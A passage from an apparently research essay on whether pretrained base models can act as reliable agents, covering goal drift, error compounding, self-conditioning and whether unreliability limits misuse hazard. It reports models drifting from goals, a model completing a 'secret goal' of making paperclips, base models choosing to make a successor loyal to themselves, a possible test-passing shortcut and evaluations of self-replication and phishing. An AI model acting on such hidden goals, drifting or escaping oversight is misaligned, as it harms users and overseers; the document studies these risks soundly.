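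One of their experiments is relevant to that assumption. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the model's task. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and tails meant calculating how best to poison a city's water supply. The message ended just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it. Post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base version gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

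So post-training can give a model a preference that shows up even in text that isn't the Assistant's. The base version treated the coin as fair, as a pure predictor should. But Marks and colleagues chose the tasks according to the post-trained model's preferences, so the result doesn't rule out other preferences in the base version. The test also measured only the probability of a word, with no actions and no multi-step loop.

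### Four kinds of failure

An agent can keep its goal and still fail to reach it. Four kinds of failure look alike in a table of success rates but have different causes.

| Failure | What happens | Cases in base models |
|---|---|---|
| Broken format | The scaffold can't run what the model writes | davinci-002 in METR's tests |
| Stalling or repetition | The actions still concern the task but make no progress | PaLM-540B on Wikipedia questions, MiMo-V2.5-Base on software repair |
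| Early stopping | The run ends before the agent has reached the goal | PaLM-540B in the robot kitchen, empty patches in software repair |
| Change of goal | The actions begin to serve a different aim | No clear case |

All the cases in the table come from multi-step runs, although PaLM's prompt in the kitchen runs didn't include the results of the robot's actions. Researchers have therefore documented the first three kinds of failure in base models carrying out tasks, but a change of goal is so far only a prediction.

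When a model's output breaks the expected format, the run gives little evidence about the model's goals. METR's scaffold ran none of the commands in davinci-002's printed output, so that run is not evidence of whether the model would have stayed on the task.

Repetition fits the simulator account well, but it would also fit almost any other account of a text predictor. An agent that repeats itself may still have its original goal. For example, when MiMo kept searching without making an edit, it was still looking in the right place.

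Early stopping is harder to classify. In the Soyuz run, PaLM-540B gave up with a sentence that also appears in its prompt, but it had not replaced the goal of checking the claim with another. In software repair, ASAP's reminder after a first empty submission offers a possible test. If the run then continues with a sensible repair, the agent had probably stopped too soon rather than changed its goal. Qin and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

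Two findings from the software tests come closest to showing a change of goal. In a few runs, a base model apparently tried to find the existing solution online. This could mean that it had replaced the goal of repairing the bug with that of getting the tests to pass, but programmers also look up fixes when they want to repair a bug. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base also often made broader changes than the bug required. It may have drifted from repairing one fault to improving the whole program, but it seems more likely that it still had the right goal and didn't understand the program, since Qin and colleagues also found many edits in the wrong place.

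The lack of a clear case of a base-model agent changing its goal is only weak evidence that these agents keep their goals. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues had a failure category for a changed goal, so they would have counted a run where the goal changed as some other kind of failure.

The tests also gave the agents few opportunities to abandon their goals. The runs were short, the prompts opened with an agent working properly, and the simulated households and software projects contained no competing tasks. An operator who connects a base model to email or the open web will have much less control over what enters its context.

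### Measurements of goal drift

No known study directly measures goal drift in a base model. The available studies test agents that follow instructions, which are almost certainly post-trained, so the results can only serve as a comparison.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions. Their example is a coding agent that may only modify certain files and respects the limit at first, but gradually extends its changes to forbidden directories. They tested agents that faced competing goals in their environment and agents that had first pursued a different goal as a means to their main one. They measured drift against a neutral baseline, which helps separate it from ordinary incompetence. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required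 them to adapt over a long period and adversarial pressure pushed them towards another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports better results for newer models. In a simulated stock market, agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, and most of them held to that goal under direct pressure to abandon it. But many of the same models drifted from it when the researchers influenced them through the content of their context. Both studies used multi-step runs.

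The simulator account predicts this kind of weakness, since a record of drifting makes further drifting a more likely continuation. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that how well a model prioritizes instructions over other text is a poor predictor of how well it resists drift, so we can't conclude that base models must be worse just because nobody has trained them to prioritize instructions. They may well drift more, but these results don't show by how much, or whether the cause would be the same.

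Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a related kind of change, in which a chat model drifts from its usual character. They recorded the internal activity of three post-trained models playing 275 roles and found a main direction of variation with roles like the Assistant at one end. Over long conversations, models moved away from that end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on how they work. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Models stayed in character during coding and other bounded tasks, which is mildly reassuring for software agents, although the study tested multi-turn conversations rather than tool-use loops.

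Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions in the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, which supports the claim that pretraining supplies the range of characters. However, they measured the base model's activity on text that the post-trained version had written. The result shows that the base model can distinguish characters as it reads, which is a different ability from staying in one character while writing.

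Kang and colleagues, who used base models to imitate human users in conversation, come closest to addressing base models themselves. They warn that a base model may lose track of a person's internal state, including long-term intentions, over a long context. They also value base models for reproducing the full range of human behaviour, including turns that are ambiguous, resistant or off-task. That range is useful in a simulated customer, but an agent that reproduces how people really work will sometimes abandon its task.

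To counter these lapses, Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidates for the next turn and an instruction-tuned model choose among them without rewriting any. They tested this only on dialogue. The same arrangement could keep an agent closer to its goal, although some of the combined system's persistence would then come from post-training.

### When the prompt describes an AI

Many agent prompts begin by stating that the agent is an AI. For a base model, this is evidence about which character the text will portray, and that character could be HAL 9000 as well as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues saw the influence of stories about AI in Claude Opus 4, a post-trained model. They started its reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal, and the model completed it with the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover.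 They think post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, directly tested how such text influences base models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they removed documents that discuss AI or portray sinister non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added synthetic articles, stories and lectures, amounting to about 1% of the total. These showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

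They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, told it that it was an AI assistant, and had it choose between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, in the misaligned option, to the AI's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Questions based on articles (%) | Questions based on textbooks (%) |
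|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

The last row is the strongest result. Tice and colleagues wrote the synthetic documents around the article questions, with nearly 3,000 documents per question for each set, so the training behind the drop from 45% to 9% came close to teaching the model the answers. But the rate fell just as sharply on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents. The model seems to have learned something general about what an AI assistant in a story would do.

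The evidence that bad examples make a base model worse is weaker. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices by six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%, and the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs had almost no preference. The model trained on ordinary data favoured the aligned action only slightly. Removing text about AI lowered the rate considerably on both sets, which suggests that ordinary web text makes a misaligned AI character somewhat more likely.

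Some of the difference remained after Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training and prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the article questions, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

Each question in these tests was a single choice between two written options, so the scores measure which action the model predicts for an AI assistant. An agent in a multi-step loop has to write its own actions, and the misaligned option may never come up, or only after twenty steps of ordinary work. By then, the log is probably much stronger evidence about the character than an opening line that calls it an AI.

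The agent's description could matter more when the log gives little guidance, such as when the agent finds a message about its own replacement. Nobody seems to have tested base models in this situation while varying both the description and the AI-related text in pretraining. The answer may also differ between generations of models. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, which is roughly where developers now add agent transcripts. A base model from 2026 may therefore associate "AI agent" more with a diligent programmer than with HAL 9000, even if its developer didn't intend it.

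## How errors build up over a run

An agent can hold to its goal for a whole run and still fail because it gets one step wrong. In the simplest model of this, every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and a single error ruins the run. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is then $p^n$, and the length at which this chance falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

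An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps and a 37% chance of completing 100. At 99.9% per step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of single steps can hide a lot of progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on such a test, but it lets the agent complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

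A small difference in accuracy per step can also lead to a large difference in how many runs two models finish. Over 30 steps, the limit in ASAP's software tests, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would finish 55% of its runs, and one that gets 99.5% right would finish 86%. A wide gap in pass@1 between a base model and its post-trained version could therefore come from a small difference at each step.

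### Corrected errors and unequal steps

The formula assumes that no error is repaired, which is wrong for most software work. For an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs none, the 50% point is at 69 steps. If the agent repaired 32% of its errors before they mattered, the 50% point would be at about 101 steps, and if it repaired 64%, at about 191. These rates are the shares of failed tests after which Qwen3.5-35B's base and post-trained versions, respectively, made a valid new edit. A valid edit often doesn't fix the fault, so the rates overstate how well both versions recover, but the example shows how much recovery can matter even when the error rate stays the same.

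The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose a repair takes 100 steps. One agent succeeds at each of 99 routine steps 99.99% of the time, but chooses the right function to change only 37% of the time. It completes about 37% of its repairs, as does a second agent with a 99% chance of success at every step. Another 100 routine steps would barely change the first agent's chance of completing a repair but would cut the second agent's to 13%.

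METR's results show how hard it is to tell these cases apart. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate then has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. This model fits METR's data reasonably well, which Ord took as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

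If an agent's failure rate is constant, the length of task it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth, so success falls off more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. Ord changed position in 2026 and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on.

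Another explanation, which Ord had already raised in a footnote in 2025, is that the agent only appears to become more reliable as it goes on, because the runs that have not yet failed are mostly on easy tasks. Suppose half of all tasks allow 99.9% success per step and the other half only 97%. Average success is then 58% at 50 steps, 48% at 100 and 41% at 200. A constant failure rate that gave 58% at 50 steps would give only 34% at 100 and 12% at 200. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can always arise in this way when the 80% length is at most a quarter of the 50% length.

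Repeated runs provide a way to tell the difference. If a task has a constant failure rate $\lambda$ and length $t$, two independent runs both succeed with probability

$$e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda (2t)},$$

which is also the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long with the same failure rate. Averaged over many tasks, the share of one-hour tasks that an agent solves twice in a row should therefore equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves once. If it solves one-hour tasks twice in a row more often than that, the failure rate probably rises within a task. Zhao found this pattern for five frontier models in METR's original data. The result rests on assumptions that the data can't verify, and it could also mean that human time is a loose measure of difficulty. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

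Artificial tasks avoid some of this ambiguity because researchers can vary the length and keep everything else fixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of curve for 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay, the shape that $p^n$ predicts, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some critical length and then dropped sharply. So $p^n$ is a fair first approximation on such tasks, but fitting better than two alternatives doesn't show that the error rate is exactly constant.

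### Why an imitator can do worse

An error can also make later errors more likely. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studied this problem in systems that learn by copying an expert, such as a program that learns to drive in a racing game from a person's recorded play. The training data contains only the situations the expert got into, so if the expert never drives into a wall, the program doesn't learn how to get away from one.

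Let $\epsilon$ be the program's chance of choosing a wrong action in the situations an expert encounters, and let $T$ be the number of steps. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, with a cost of at most 1 per step, then the learned policy $\pi$ and the expert's policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

The square comes from multiplying two numbers that grow with the length of the run: the number of steps at which the program can make its first mistake, and the number of later steps which that mistake can affect. With an error rate of 0.1% and a run of 100 steps, the program would make 0.1 mistakes per run on average if each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred. If every step after the first mistake were also a mistake, the average would be about five, which is half the theorem's limit of ten.

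In both cases, about 90% of runs contain no mistakes, but in the other 10%, a program that can't recover gets about half of the steps wrong. This doesn't matter for an agent whose work counts only if every step is right, so the estimate $p^n$ doesn't need to be lowered. It matters a lot when a failed run can do damage, because the damage continues for as long as the agent keeps acting.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how to avoid the quadratic growth. The learner acts by itself, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on these examples along with the old ones. Over several rounds, this trains the learner on situations that its own mistakes lead to. The extra cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action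 can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the growth is linear.

Pretraining resembles the method with the quadratic bound, since the model predicts the next token of text that someone else wrote. Fine-tuning on other agents' successful runs has the same weakness. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because the model trains on situations it got into itself. But the bound is a worst case, and a base model's training data is much more varied than recordings of a perfect driver. It includes many accounts of people who broke something, read the error message and fixed it, so a base model has seen examples of recovery, though not from its own mistakes.

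### Treating one's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that remains even if the model predicts the expert perfectly. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records that don't show what the expert knew learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

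Both predictions are correct as long as the expert is playing. If the model plays instead, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is in that box, because it treats its own random choice as one made by someone who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The same thing could happen in a tool-use loop. In an invented example, a bug is equally likely to be in a project's parser or its date module, and the bug report doesn't indicate which. The programmers in the pretraining data knew their projects well and opened the faulty file first 90% of the time. The model opens the parser, and the code looks fine. Code looks fine 30% of the time when it is faulty and 90% of the time when it is sound.

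Let $\theta$ be the location of the bug, $a$ the model's choice of file and $o$ what it sees there. A model that continues the log as if a programmer had written it uses the formula on the left. The correct formula, on the right, omits the term for the action, and the notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the action as the model's own intervention:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

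| Probability that the bug is in the parser (%) | Action counts as evidence | Action doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model acts | 50 | 50 |
| After it chooses the parser | 90 | 50 |
| After the parser's code looks fine | 75 | 25 |

The model would keep searching the parser even though the odds are three to one against it. To an observer, this would look like stubbornness or repetition.

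The character, however, exists only in the text, so the model can correctly use its own actions as evidence about the character. Ortega and colleagues make a similar, more general point that whether an action is evidence depends on what caused what.

Self-delusion requires that the person in the training data knew something the model can't see. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the observations reveal that knowledge, as when a bug report names the faulty function. Agent transcripts in pretraining should also help, since an agent that starts with only the task description has no hidden knowledge. But keeping only the successful transcripts probably brings some of the problem back. An agent that opened the right file by luck is more likely to succeed, so guesses in the selected runs look better informed than they were.

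This argument is about ideal predictors, and it doesn't show how much self-delusion contributes to any real language model's failures.

### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues measured how a model's own errors affect its later work. They gave language models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between -99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to reply with only the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

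The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the run went on, whereas $p^n$ assumes it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so old errors carried forward can't explain the decline. The growing length of the context could have caused it, or the earlier errors in the context could have made new ones more likely.

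To separate these causes, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

Larger models were much more accurate over long runs. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose, so scale didn't remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that makes few-shot prompts work, because a model that is good at continuing the pattern in its context will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

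Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before each answer showed little of the effect when thinking was enabled. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started more or less afresh, and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

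Prompting ordinary models (Gemma3) to reason step by step did not stop them from self-conditioning when the history contained written reasoning with errors. This is closer to the situation of a base model in ReAct or ASAP, whose thoughts stay in the context for the rest of the run. Instructions to check earlier answers had mixed results, partly because the checking used up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors. Deleting old turns helped, but only because this task requires just the latest total. A software agent that lost its old turns would also lose what it had learned about the code.

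Sinha and colleagues, like a related study by Serval, tested only chat, instruction-tuned or thinking models, not base models. If self-conditioning comes from continuing the pattern in the context, base models should be at least as prone to it, since pretraining trains models only to continue text. PaLM-540B's loops on Wikipedia questions are only weak evidence for this.

Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from realistic agent tasks, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, but they acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective on these tasks. The experiments with planted errors are much better evidence, because the researchers controlled the cause.

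*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured three kinds of error separately over 400 steps. Qwen3-8B, with thinking disabled, processed a list of records. At each step, it had to add two numbers, increase a counter by one and report whether it had seen the record's code before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. The rate of addition errors was roughly stable, but the rate of errors in recognising old codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards.

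Part of that rise came from harder steps, because codes last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier could appear only later in a run. Among codes seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. But it wrongly reported new codes as old much more often late in the run. A single error rate for the whole run would not have shown these differences.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's own earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false value without ever correcting it. This differs from self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it, because each new step was correct given the previous one. When a line before each new record gave the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run. A scaffold can supply such a line only if it can determine the true state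 independently of the model, which is easy for a count of records but hard for the cause of a bug.

### Eight runs of the same task

If random slips were the main cause of failure, an agent that failed a task should have a fair chance on its next attempt. The repeated runs of open base models on software repair make it possible to check this. With SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 34.23% of the 500 tasks in an average run. If every task had had that same chance in every run, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight runs would have been

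$$1 - (1 - 0.3423)^8 \approx 96\%,$$

and the expected number of tasks solved all eight times would have been $500 \times 0.3423^8 \approx 0.1$. Qin and colleagues observed 56.20% and 67 tasks.

| Runs | Solved at least once, if all tasks were alike (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 50.2 |
| 8 | 96.5 | 56.2 |

The model failed 219 tasks in all eight runs. On the 214 tasks that it solved only some of the time, its average success rate was about 49%. As with Qwen3-30B, success and failure are concentrated in particular tasks, so retries help much less than they would if errors were independent. After four failed runs on a task, four more have about a 12% chance of producing a success. If all tasks were equally difficult, the chance would be 81%.

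Pass@1 and pass@2 also show how well the result of one run predicts the next. The share of tasks on which two runs both succeed is twice pass@1 minus pass@2. Dividing that share by pass@1 gives the chance that a second run succeeds after a success, and a similar calculation gives the chance after a failure.

| Base model | Pass@1 (%) | Second run succeeds after a success (%) | Second run succeeds after a failure (%) |
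|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 77 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 75 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 60 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 33 | 5 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 | 34 | 5 |

When one of the two strongest models solves a task once, it is likely to solve it again. The weakest models usually fail on a second attempt at a task they have just solved, so luck plays a larger part in their successes. Post-trained agents also often get the same result each time they run a task. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, all runs of a task in METR's data had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

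Agreement between runs doesn't rule out slips. A task may have a low success rate because the model nearly always gets one decision wrong, or because the task requires many more steps than the others, each with a small risk of a slip. These figures don't show which explanation is right, although Qin and colleagues found that Qwen often edited the wrong layer of a program, which suggests bad decisions.

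Failures were nearly as concentrated in particular tasks when the runs had no borrowed opening steps, so those steps, which were the same in all eight earlier runs, are probably not the main cause. Without them, Qwen3.5-35B solved 24% of the 100-task subset in an average run and 41% at least once in three runs. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have solved 56% at least once.

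## Whether unreliability limits the hazard or delays it

A base model in 2026 would frustrate anyone who wanted to do harm with it. Even the best ones fail more than 60% of software repairs on a single attempt, and they often keep going after the work is done. But this unreliability may only delay the harm, rather than limit it, until somebody supplies a better model, a better prompt or a little more training.

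### The argument for a limit

The strongest form of the argument that unreliability limits the hazard has three premises. Serious harm usually takes many steps, and an agent that stalls, stops early or makes one irreversible mistake won't complete them. Even ordinary performance requires a special format and often a few opening steps from a stronger agent. And if the user fine-tunes the model to fix these problems, it is no longer a base model, so its competence isn't evidence that base models are hazardous.

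Recent evidence supports the second premise. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving them only the task statement and no earlier steps to continue. These are their pass@1 scores, in per cent, alongside those of the post-trained versions.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0 | 70.7 |
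| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0 | 38.8 |

Someone who downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and gave it a task in this way would have got nothing. But the model very probably knew a lot about repairing software, given what it could do after post-training, so its score of zero looks more like a failure to work within the scaffold than a lack of knowledge.

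Qwen3.5-35B is the only model that both Yu and colleagues and Qin and colleagues tested, and their results for its base version are similar. It scored 20.2% in Yu and colleagues' tests and 24% on Qin and colleagues' smaller set of tasks when they gave it no opening steps. Much of the apparent conflict between the two groups' findings therefore comes from their choice of models. Qin and colleagues didn't test Yu and colleagues' other five models, so we don't know how many of the models that scored zero would still do so in a format designed for text continuation.

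A special format is also a weak barrier, because only one person has to design it. Qin and colleagues have described theirs in full, so anyone can copy it. Opening steps are harder to get for a harmful task. ASAP takes them from post-trained models, many of which would refuse to begin such a task. The user could write the steps by hand, which requires knowing how to start, or get them from a capable model that doesn't refuse, but someone who has such a model has little reason to use a base model.

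The premise about long tasks is the strongest of the three, but it assumes the agent works alone. A person who understands the task can check each stage, go back to the last good one when the agent goes wrong, and end the run when the work is complete. So unreliability hinders unskilled users and unsupervised agents much more than it hinders an expert who wants to save time.

Fine-tuning produces a different model, but whether that matters depends on the decision being made. An organisation that runs a base model as an adviser on its own computers can choose not to tune it, so it can reasonably ignore what a tuned version would do. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights has to consider tuned versions too, because other people will then have whatever agents they can make from those weights.

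### The argument for a delay

The opposing view is that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to remove each of these obstacles. Qwen's base model of roughly 30 billion parameters scored 7% on software repair in the Qwen3 generation, reported in May 2025, and 34% in the Qwen3.5 generation, announced in February 2026. Light fine-tuning raised the Qwen3 model's score to nearly 20%. When success is easy to check, the user can also run an unreliable agent many times and keep only the results that work.

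Nine months is a useful rough estimate of how long a delay might last, but it comes from one pair of models and one kind of task. Progress between generations isn't guaranteed either, since Yu and colleagues report scores of zero for recent models, some of them very strong after post-training. Qwen's improvement may owe a lot to agent transcripts in the pretraining data. If so, developers could partly control the length of the delay by choosing what to leave out of that data.

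Software is an especially favourable case for improvement because it has huge amounts of public text and automatic tests, and developers can generate as many successful transcripts as their budgets allow. We shouldn't expect base models to improve as quickly at tasks that people rarely write down or can check only by trying them in the world. There is therefore a strong case that unreliability only delays the hazard in programming and closely similar tasks, but this is much less certain elsewhere.

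### What evaluators think a failed test proves

METR, then called ARC Evals, faced the same question with some of the first agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an agent could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself without help. The researchers gave four agents 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks.

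Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to survive and spread by themselves. But they wrote that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because other people could fine-tune the same model, write a better scaffold or build tools for it. They judged it highly unlikely that casual users without access to fine-tuning could come close to that ability. In their view, then, unreliability limits the hazard from casual users but at most delays it when people can fine-tune the model.

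They had some evidence that fine-tuning mattered. The release version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version, although OpenAI had tuned it to be more helpful and harmless, not to do these tasks. The early version also had a shorter context, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. Evidence that scaffolds could improve came from an outside programmer working on a laptop, who reported in *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* that a home-made GPT-4 agent had completed every task that any of the original four agents had, and had also created a Bitcoin wallet, which none of them had done. The conditions weren't identical, but the result shows that matching a professional evaluation took little effort.

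All these agents ran on post-trained models. Kinniment and colleagues use the term "base model" to mean whichever model an agent runs on. Their reasoning applies more strongly to models that have only been pretrained, because these have more to gain from tuning.

Later guidance from METR (2024) builds that reasoning into the tests by recommending that they measure what a model can do after a plausible amount of further improvement. One reason is that somebody may modify the model if its developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee has access to them. Another is that, even when nobody can access the weights, it is hard to bound what clever prompts and tools could achieve.

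OpenAI applied this approach before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of post-trained models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, training it with a web browser on biological tasks and in a coding environment on hacking challenges. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models.

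This is a reasonable case for a limit, because people with excellent resources tried hard to produce a dangerous agent from those weights and failed. But their result depends on the training methods of 2025, and somebody may find better ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of such attempts "a messy empirical question". It defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve. By that definition, a base model's pass@1 isn't a capability evaluation, because it measures only how often the model succeeded with one prompt and scaffold.

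### Free retries and single attempts

How much protection unreliability gives depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $s$ and ends the opportunity for good with probability $w$. Otherwise nothing changes and the person can try again. With unlimited attempts, the chance of eventually succeeding is

$$\frac{s}{s+w}.$$

If failures never end the opportunity, $w$ is zero and any positive $s$ is enough in the long run. If most failures do end it, retrying hardly helps.

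In an invented example of the first kind, a person has a copy of a program and wants to find an input that crashes it, since a crash may point to a security flaw. The person can run everything on a private computer, and a crash is obvious when it happens. Suppose the agent finds such an input in 2% of runs for one program in four, and never for the other three. Its average success rate is only 0.5%, but 200 runs on a program with the 2% rate have a 98% chance of producing at least one crash.

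For one program chosen in advance, the chance of a crash is still only about 25%, because the agent's failures are concentrated in particular programs. That concentration also made retries less useful in the software tests. It matters much less to a person who doesn't mind which program crashes. With 200 runs on each of ten such programs, the chance of at least one crash is about 94%.

Suppose someone uses an agent to talk one particular official into sending a confidential file. Each message has a 5% chance of working and a 45% chance of making the official suspicious, after which no further message will work. Unlimited attempts raise the chance of success only from 5% to 10%, so the person needs a better agent to do much better.

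People can sometimes get many attempts at a task that seems to allow only one. The agent could write a hundred drafts, and a person could send only the most convincing one. A fraudster could also send one message each to thousands of people and not care who replies, which gives the fraudster thousands of attempts. Kinniment and colleagues similarly warned that even crude crimes could do serious damage if large numbers of agents committed them.

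Access to the model matters as much as the task.

| Access to the base model | Failures are free and success is easy to check | One attempt at a particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Completions only | A delay, unless the provider intervenes | A limit for most users at present |
| Downloadable weights | A delay | A limit without further training, possibly only a delay with it |
| Inside the developer | A short delay | A delay until post-training, subject to the developer's own controls |

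A user with completions-only access sends text to a provider and gets back a continuation. A skilled user can write a scaffold, borrow a good format and retry many times, and so get much better results than a plain request would produce. But the user can't train the model, and the provider can look for suspicious patterns, limit the number of runs or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights removes those controls. Users can fine-tune the model, run it as often as their hardware allows, and combine it with better scaffolds that appear years later. Findings about the original model remain true, but over time they become less relevant to what people can do with it. The danger a release adds also depends on what other models are available. OpenAI found that another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of its biological tests. A base model that needs a lot of work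 may add little danger if a competent open agent is already available.

A base model is usually an intermediate product for its developer. Yu and colleagues compare two versions of DeepSeek's larger V4 model, and its score on software repair rose from zero in the base version to 80.6% in the post-trained one. The base version's weakness would therefore limit the hazard only until post-training was complete. Kinniment and colleagues urge anyone assessing a planned training run to consider the most powerful agents that people might make from the resulting model. They also warn that their tests give little assurance about a next generation trained with a hundred times the effective compute, unless developers run further tests during pretraining.

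### Characters that nobody chose

A base model might also imitate a harmful character when its operator means no harm. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose getting useful work from powerful predictive models by having them predict what capable people would write. They consider the imitation of harmful characters the major challenge for this proposal.

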